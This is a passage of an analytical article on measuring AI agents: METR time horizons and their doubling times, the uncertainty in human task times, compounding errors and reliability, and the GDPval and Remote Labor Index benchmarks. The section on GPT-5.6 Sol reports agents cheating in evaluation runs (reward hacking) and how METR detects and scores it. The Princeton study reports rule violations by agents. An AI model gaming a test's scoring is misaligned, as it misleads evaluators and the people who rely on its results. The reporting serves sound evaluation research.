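The rounded figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 after the correction are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon changed substantially with the procedure, from 138 minutes with the original tasks to 214 minutes with the enlarged suite and about three hours after the correction.

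METR calculates the intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and runs from its data, refitting the curve each time, and measuring how much the results vary. Most of the variation comes from the tasks, because two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. If a sample contains easy ones, every model's horizon goes up together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any single horizon.

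By early 2026 the suite was running out of hard tasks. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end, because the model failed too few tasks to show where its success rate drops. According to a METR employee's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for the same winter described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

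### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

Because the data contain so few failures, how METR counts a few runs can change the horizon a lot. For example, METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the model's horizon is 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts runs in which the agent cheated.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such reward hacking. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores. METR can count a run with a confirmed cheat as a failure, leave it out, or keep the script's passing score. Counting it as a failure always gives the shortest horizon, and keeping the passing score always gives the longest.

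A small invented example shows why the differences get so large. An agent succeeds in seven of eight runs on a one-hour task, six of eight on a four-hour task and five of eight on a sixteen-hour task, but it cheated in two of its successful sixteen-hour runs. The fitted horizon is about 10 hours if those two runs count as failures, 17 hours if they are excluded and 41 hours if they count as successes. How two of the 24 runs are scored therefore changes the result fourfold. The 41-hour figure is extrapolated beyond the data, because with the cheats counted as successes the agent succeeds more than half the time even on the longest task.

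For someone who wants the work done, a run where the agent cheated is a failure, because cheating doesn't make the trading simulator faster. It's less obvious how to count the run when estimating capability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly, and counting a failure would then underestimate the agent. Leaving the run out assumes instead that the agent would have done as well on the tasks where it cheated as on comparable tasks where it didn't. Agents may well cheat more often when they are stuck, which would make that assumption false.

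The range from 11 to 270 hours covers about 4.6 doublings, or well over a year of progress at any of METR's recent growth rates. METR did not consider the June figures robust. Only the lowest of the three is below the suite's 16-hour limit, so the other two would have been doubtful even without cheating.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next major update, a task suite called TH2, on 20 November 2026, with longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the suite and a new capability index called MCI. The earlier warnings about saturation apply to TH1.1, and they no longer imply that METR can't measure frontier models.

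Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, have a time horizon of about one human work week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth per year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both figures reached the press through the news site The Information.

A rough check against the older suite gives nearly the same rate. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025, and Astra, released 13 months later, has one of about 40 hours. That is a 13-fold increase, or 3.7 doublings of about three and a half months each. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, especially when they were measured on different suites, but the agreement suggests that the new tasks haven't changed the measured rate much.

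The METR employee's post also suggests a horizon of one week. The employee argued that after ten more months of progress at the recent pace, agents would be unlikely to still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to Faisal. Measured times were already scarce for long tasks in TH1.1, where METR had them for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. Very long tasks are hard to time because paying several professionals to spend a week each on one is expensive, and some of them will fail. The longest tasks, which now determine the horizons of the best agents, therefore have the least reliable lengths.

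### Doubling times and the periods they cover

Reports of "the" doubling time range from three months to seven, mostly because they cover different periods.

| Source | Models released | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4-fold |
| METR, original suite | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6-fold |
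| METR, original suite | from 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6-fold |
| METR, TH1.1 | from 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| METR, original suite | from 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| METR, TH1.1 | from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update, via Faisal | recent models | about 110 days | 10-fold |

All the figures in this table from METR's own suites predate the March correction, which lowered recent horizons and so would slightly lengthen the later doubling times. Even so, growth has clearly been faster since 2023 or 2024 than over the whole period. Some accounts of the November update confuse these two rates. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but it showed one every seven months.

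The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR moved to TH1.1, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes made the trend line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It considers the new suite better, but it had no fixed rule for choosing tasks, so part of the faster growth came from the choice of tasks.

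Extrapolations are very sensitive to the assumed doubling time. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and projected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 that doubled every 3.6 months would reach that length in the spring of 2027. Nobody has tested whether the trend holds for tasks that long. A test would need a suite of tasks lasting several weeks, with credible measurements of how long they take people.

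To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Repeating an action that didn't work caused 12 of GPT-4's failures and only 2 of o1's. o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 runs compared with GPT-4's 8, though its failures were on harder tasks. The drop in repeated actions suggests that much of the gain came from models responding better to their own mistakes.

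METR's change of evaluation software gives a limited check on how much the harness affects the time horizon. For TH1.1, METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 56 and 57. In a separate comparison on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its harness suited them slightly better, but their horizons stayed within the margins of error. These differences are tiny compared with the growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5. However, both systems run the model in a fairly simple loop with tools, so the comparison doesn't show what a much better harness could add.

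### Whose hours?

The human times could be wrong. If they were all too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. Multiplying *h* by a constant *c* adds log *c* to log *h*, which shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people's times, would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

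METR may underestimate agents' time horizons because it leaves out failed attempts when it averages how long people take on a task. In the original paper, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute. If someone gives up after six hours, the task would have taken them more than six hours, but the average doesn't include this information. When ErnestScribbler included the failures, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

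METR may have underestimated the growth rate if it gave its harder tasks to its more skilled people. Its estimates of how long those tasks take an ordinary professional would then be too low, and so would its estimates of recent models' horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

How well people know the project makes a larger difference to how long a task takes them. Kwa and colleagues took a small set of issues from METR's own code and timed both its maintainers and contractors who had never seen it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

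If the same ratios held for longer tasks, a task at a one-week horizon would take a newcomer 40 hours, but an employee who already knows the code would need only roughly two to eight. Much of the newcomer's week goes into reading unfamiliar files and finding out how the parts fit together. An agent does this very quickly, so it saves a newcomer a lot of time but a maintainer much less. The ratios come from only a few issues, and they could well be smaller for long projects, since a newcomer learns the code along the way.

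The measured growth rate can also depend on how human task times are estimated. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time for recent models was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates are too low mainly for the easy tasks, where a contractor would spend most of the time getting familiar with the code. If so, the estimates exaggerate the difference in length between easy and hard tasks, and an agent that advances from one to the other appears to have improved more than it has.

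### Ten times longer isn't always equally harder

The logistic curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for an agent rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a human needs, so going from three minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates the relationship between task difficulty and human time from the data instead of assuming its form. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers how hard each question is from who gets it right, and then fits a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. On METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range. Between two and 30 minutes, though, it hardly rises, so a model that gets slightly better in this region gains a much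 longer time horizon.

This could explain some of the faster growth since 2024. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, the horizon on the TH1.1 tasks rose from about five minutes to about an hour, doubling every two and a half months. Most of that rise was through the easy stretch. The easy stretch cannot explain the growth since then, because GPT-5 was already well past 30 minutes, and the horizon still doubled about every three and a half months from GPT-5 to Astra. The fast recent trend therefore looks real, but comparisons between early and later models are less trustworthy than the straight line on METR's chart suggests.

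Fithian's horizons also predict agents' successes better than METR's do on data left out of the fit. He recommends publishing horizons with plots that show how well human time tracks difficulty, and the November update has an appendix of such diagnostics.

### Work that a script cannot check

METR's critics object most to the kind of task it uses. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are so artificial, and the human sample so small and unrepresentative, that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of his case comes from METR's own list of limitations. A script must be able to score each task, which rules out most questions of taste or priority. The agent does not have to coordinate with anyone, rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and can usually undo a mistake.

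To look for the effect of such differences within their own suite, Kwa and colleagues rated its longer tasks on 16 factors that make work messy, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. Witkin is therefore right that the horizon overstates what agents can do in an ordinary job, but he goes too far in concluding that the trend carries no information. However, even the messiest task in the suite had to be scorable by a script, so the result covers only a narrow part of the range from tidy to messy.

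Other METR work also suggests a sizeable difference in level. Agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when tests scored it, and the same was true when maintainers reviewed their SWE-bench patches. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

A time horizon can also underestimate what an agent can do. The METR employee's post mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a compiler for the C programming language, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but far better than the agents' horizons would have suggested. Both projects have unusually precise specifications, and a compiler can be tested on many existing programs. An agent that gets reliable feedback every few minutes can work through a very long task as a series of short ones.

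Developers can also train models more easily on work that can be checked automatically. Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade each attempt. Code and mathematics can be graded automatically, whereas it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review's account of the November update, gives this as a reason for the rapid gains in code and mathematics. Most tasks in METR's suite would be convenient for training, so scores on it should rise faster than performance on work that can't be checked quickly. Company data collected in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also suggest this, with 80% horizons of minutes on internal research tasks.

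For the November update, METR added tasks that require judgement and give the agent no quick signal that it is on the right track. In one, a model had to design a new evaluation of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. The model had to decide what was worth measuring, foresee how an agent might exploit the scoring, and keep the cost reasonable. METR's staff scored the designs. METR's researchers ordinarily do this work themselves, and automating it is a plausible step in automating AI research.

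They found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. It also reported that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if the bar is an acceptable design, since a researcher can find a colleague's proposal competent and still not want to spend several weeks building it. On this reading, the best models now write passable proposals instead of poor ones, but METR still has to design its own evaluations.

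In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophers disagree about which arguments are good, so the result depends partly on whose judgements serve as the reference. The test is still informative, because a model can't run code to find the answer, and because judging other people's reasoning is a large part of research.

Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. METR has only a few such tasks, and its staff have to read every answer. Moving from clearly below a bar to borderline above it within a year is progress, but the scale has too few steps to calculate a doubling time, or to tell whether judgement is improving more slowly than time horizons, which grow tenfold a year, or only started from further behind.

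## Reliability: repeated runs and errors over many steps

An agent with a time horizon of one work week still fails half the time on tasks of that length. An employer deciding whether to rely on it would also want to know whether it fails on the same tasks every time, and how much catching a failure costs.

### How step errors add up

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. Setting this equal to a success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the longest task that the agent completes at that rate:

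*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |

When *p* is close to 1, the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score but makes the feasible task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that agents can improve much faster than single-step scores. Each further halving of the error rate doubles the feasible length again but adds less to a short-task benchmark score than the previous halving.

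The formula assumes that *p* stays the same throughout, that errors are independent, and that the agent never repairs one. If the agent notices and fixes a share *r* of its errors, only (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) of its steps end in a lasting mistake. An agent with 99% success per step that repairs nine errors in ten can therefore take about 693 steps before its chance of success falls to 50%, the same as an agent with 99.9% success per step and no repairs. Without repairs, it could take only about 69. A test of single steps would not measure this improvement. Better repair probably explains part of the improvement from GPT-4 to o1, since o1 was much less likely to repeat an action that had failed.

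### Errors that lead to more errors

To test whether *p* stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and had them answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts by turn 15. If *p* were constant, it would have to be below about 95.5% to produce that many failures. Since the model was nearly perfect on the first turn, it must have got worse as it went along.

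The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than on the first turn, because long inputs are harder to handle. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost no such drop. But they also made more mistakes when their history contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue an error-filled record with more errors.

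Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the old answers from the input also helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their work helped only partly. Changes to training or the harness can therefore reduce self-conditioning.

Among the frontier models of 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would get each addition right about 99.99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 99.95%. A benchmark with a few hundred one-step questions could not distinguish the two models.

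Keeping a running total is very different from an agent's usual work. Each turn has one correct action, and the scoring gives no credit for correcting an earlier total, whereas a coding agent can run the tests, find its mistake and fix it. The experiment therefore shows that errors can lead to more errors, but not how often this happens in practice.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers tasks closer to business decisions, with 10,664 runs of nine models. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell with task length about as *p*ⁿ predicts. In the other eight, it followed a threshold or cliff pattern, in which strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. Testing such a model only on shorter tasks would not reveal this failure.

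### Two agents that both score 50%

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this, along with a benchmark of simulated customer service. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to exchange an item. The agent has to follow the shop's policies and use tools to look up or change records. At the end, a script checks whether the database is in the correct state. *CAST* (2026), which still uses the benchmark to evaluate newly trained agents, lists 115 retail tasks and 15 tools, seven of which can change the data.

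The measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all of *k* separate runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An agent with six successes in eight runs has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, and a pass^4 of 15/70, or 21%. The benchmark's result is the average over all tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o solved less than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

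Consider a steady agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and an erratic agent that has an even chance on every task:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds in all eight runs (pass^8) | 50% | 0.4% |
| Succeeds in at least one of eight runs | 50% | 99.6% |

A company that can't check the results is better off with the steady agent, because the company can find out which tasks the agent handles and delegate only those. If the company can easily test which results are good, the erratic agent is far better, because eight attempts at a task almost always include a success.

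When an agent repeats one of METR's tasks, it usually gets the same result. Fithian's statistical study of the time horizon, cited in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), found that an agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. Running an agent again therefore helps on only a minority of these tasks.

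### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to METR's data, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. In his model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each of those minutes. Its success rate then falls with task length like the amount of a radioactive substance over time:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

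Here *t* is the human time for the task and *T*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data.

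Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model much worse. On METR's first suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. It also predicts that Opus 4.5 would fail on 6% of 27-minute tasks, but the measured 80% horizon implies that it failed on 20%, about three times as many.

Part of the misfit comes from measurement. The interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and METR (2026) wrote in a January note that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. The fitting penalty that METR corrected in March also contributed, because it raised the 50% horizons of strong models and, according to METR (2026), generally lowered 80% horizons. But even with a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours and the same 80% horizon, the ratio would be only 0.13.

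The chance of failure per minute might instead fall as a task goes on, for instance if most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start. In February 2026, Ord replaced the constant rate with a declining one in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He relied on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ), in which κ below 1 means a declining failure rate. Hamilton found κ values around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people, so people's success falls off more slowly on very long tasks. A κ of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to the result for Opus 4.5 but still too high. Ord had expected the fit to give a more human-like κ for that model and was puzzled that it didn't.

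The same pattern can arise even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of seven hours on four fifths of tasks and ten minutes on the remaining fifth. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 4 hours 45 minutes and its 80% horizon is 26 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. The agent fails early on the tasks it is bad at, so the longer successes come from the other tasks, and the overall failure rate appears to decline. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

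This mixture seems the more plausible explanation, because tasks that take people equally long clearly differ in difficulty for a model. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, analysed METR's data with a statistical model that allows for such differences. According to Zhao, Moss's 80% horizons change by about a factor of ten depending on whether they describe a typical task of a given length or an average over all tasks of that length. In the invented example, the 80% horizon is 2 hours 15 minutes for the tasks that suit the agent and 26 minutes overall.

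Zhao proves that METR's curve alone can't show that the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and proposes a test based on repeated runs. If the rate is constant within each task, requiring two successes in a row has the same effect as doubling the task's length, and requiring four should make the horizon four times shorter. Another analysis, cited by Zhao, found that requiring four made the horizon only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests either that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, as it would if errors led to further errors, or that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs.

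Neither conclusion is secure. Zhao has to assume that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. For METR's enlarged suite, the evidence of a rising rate disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. The paper is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants produced much of its mathematics and text, though Zhao reports checking their work. The paper still makes a good case against treating the declining rate as established.

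These disagreements matter most for work that requires near certainty. The half-life model, applied to Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through the two measured points, gives about seven seconds. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon with the tasks they had.

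### The Princeton study

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured reliability directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), instead of deriving it from a curve. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used τ-bench and GAIA, which has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code. They kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

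The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made 20% of tool calls run into a simulated fault. They then calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, new data formats and reworded instructions |
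| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence was closer to their average success rate. But they still often failed tasks that they had solved in another run, and rewording the instructions still caused many of them to fail. On GAIA, they got no better at distinguishing their wrong answers from their right ones. On τ-bench, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying which results were correct,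 and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. For those tasks, a company couldn't save much work by checking only the results for which the agent reported low confidence.

The study supports the claim that reliability rose more slowly than accuracy, but some of the lag comes from the scoring. Most models were already close to the maximum for handling tool faults and new data formats, so those measures had little room to rise. The measure of consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

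(2*q* − 1)²

where *q* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score of 1. If it improves from a 10% chance on every task to a 50% chance, its true consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although it has become much more capable. Five runs are also few: the erratic agent would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, through luck alone.

METR's results up to early 2025 don't show the same lag. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207 days, so the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time grew about as fast as the length they could complete half the time. The two studies measure different things. METR's 80% horizon rises when agents succeed more often on tasks of a given length, even if they remain just as unpredictable on harder ones. The Princeton measures track how predictably agents behave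 on a fixed set of tasks, including those they are bad at.

The Princeton results first appeared in February 2026. A revised version added models released that April and May, and the conclusion still held. The revision has no results for later models such as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers used only one harness per benchmark, and plan to test Claude Code and Codex.

### When failures are cheap

Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on whether anyone reviews its work before it takes effect. A programmer can easily reject a coding assistant's poor suggestion, but a customer-service agent that refunds the wrong amount has already moved the money. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation in their τ-bench runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may therefore be a good assistant but unsuitable for running unsupervised.

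The cost of checking can be put into a simple formula. If an attempt costs *a*, a check costs *c*, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, then the average cost of one good result is

(*a* + *c*) / *q*

Suppose a person could write a report in two hours, and an agent gets it right half the time at negligible cost. The person would have to check two attempts on average to get one good report. If each check takes 20 minutes, that adds up to 40 minutes. If each check takes 90 minutes, it adds up to three hours, and the person would be better off writing the report. This calculation assumes that the check catches every failure, which the test suites of SWE-bench Verified do not. It also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, but on a task that the agent always fails, retrying only adds cost.

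An unreliable agent can often still be useful for research, drafting and optimisation, provided that someone can quickly recognise a good result and a bad one does no harm. An agent needs a much higher success rate to send payments, delete records or advise customers without supervision, because checking afterwards may be too late to prevent harm. For coding, the required success rate depends on whether the agent works on a copy of the project or on the live system.

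Checks during a task help even more than a check at the end. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps and can't repair its mistakes has about a one in 1,000 chance of completing a 690-step task. Suppose the task is instead divided into ten parts of 69 steps, each with a test that catches every mistake and lets the agent redo the part. Each attempt at a part has about a 50% chance of success, so the agent needs around 20 attempts to finish all ten. That is roughly 1,400 steps, about twice as many as a perfect run, with no improvement in the model.

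## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: professional work judged by people

A coding agent can run tests as it works and redo whatever fails, but a person has to judge whether a floor plan or an advertisement is good enough. Two benchmarks built in 2025 rely on such judgements. OpenAI built GDPval, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against professionals on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

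### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work, chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with 14 years of experience on average wrote the tasks based on their own jobs. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced for it. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the reported scores come from 220 that OpenAI published. The median task in this subset takes a professional five hours.

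The requests are very precise. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reproduces a request for a one-page stage plot for a touring band. The request lists every musician's microphones and monitors and places the drummer's monitor at about the ten o'clock position. It also specifies which way to number the monitors and where on the page to put the input and output lists.

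An expert from the same occupation then ranks the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be at least as good as the professional's. A score near 50% means that the experts had no strong overall preference for the human's work, because a second, equally good professional would win half of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The score does not mean that the model could do 47.6% of the work in these occupations.

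Among OpenAI's models, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 was especially accurate, but more than half of its PDFs contained black squares where characters should have been. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that made it convert its pages to images and inspect them before submitting. The prompt eliminated the squares and raised the win rate by five points, more than the difference between o3 and GPT-5.

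### What a win rate is worth

A deliverable that loses a comparison can still be usable. Other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses and rated about 29% bad or catastrophic, including 3% that were catastrophic. They preferred GPT-5's version in another 23% and found the rest, nearly half, acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If these shares hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about four in five of all its deliverables were usable.

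Even so, Patwardhan and colleagues found only modest savings once they included the time to check the work. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) · *H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time, *H* the expert's own working time and *w* the win rate. For GPT-5, *M* was about 4.5 minutes, *R* was 109 and *H* was 404. With *w* = 0.39, the total is 360 minutes, so the expert finishes 1.12 times as fast as without the model. GPT-5 on its own was 90 times as fast as the expert.

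With the same review time, a model has to win about 28% of comparisons before it saves any time. GPT-4o was below this level and would have made the expert slower. A win rate of 100% would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast, because the review would still take 109 minutes. As scores rise, time saved can therefore stay at or below zero, then grow quickly, then level off unless reviewing also gets faster.

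This calculation probably underestimates the savings from GPT-5, because an expert could fix an acceptable draft instead of starting again. But it also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes the expert misses, which would reduce the savings.

### GDPval-AA: one harness for every model

In the original GDPval study, OpenAI's models had web search and a code execution tool, while Claude ran in Anthropic's own app, which can create files. The scores therefore compared combinations of model and software. Artificial Analysis's version, GDPval-AA, gives every model the same harness, Stirrup, with a command line and a web browser.

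It also changed the grader. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the first version used the model Gemini 3 Pro to compare two models' deliverables. The current version uses a panel of judges, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Both versions turn the comparisons into Elo ratings, a system from chess. On the usual scale, the chance that a judge prefers model A to model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

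*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so these three are effectively tied. Claude Opus 5, released two months before Opus 5.5, scored 1730. The 136-point difference means judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work over Opus 5's about 69% of the time.

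Ratings from different versions are not comparable. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on version 2, 131 points above the same model's rating on version 2.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) reset the scale's reference point in September, and the current version fixes the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Version 2 had used human professional work as its reference, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. With a model as the reference, a rating no longer shows how an agent compares with a professional, which was the point of the original benchmark.

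The 220 tasks are also public, so developers can practise on them. Artificial Analysis still publishes GDPval-AA but no longer includes it in its main Intelligence Index.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought finished projects from freelancers, most of them on the platform Upwork. The 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, 3D modelling, architecture, game development and music. They took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total and cost about $144,000, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200 per project.

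In one project, the client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone. The agent gets a photograph and a table of measurements, and has to return a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in two kinds of gold. In another, the agent has to make a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company from a recorded voice-over.

Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's for each project, and the majority decides whether the project counts towards the automation rate. It counts if the agent's work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. If the professional's work has a small flaw, the evaluators excuse similar flaws in the agent's.

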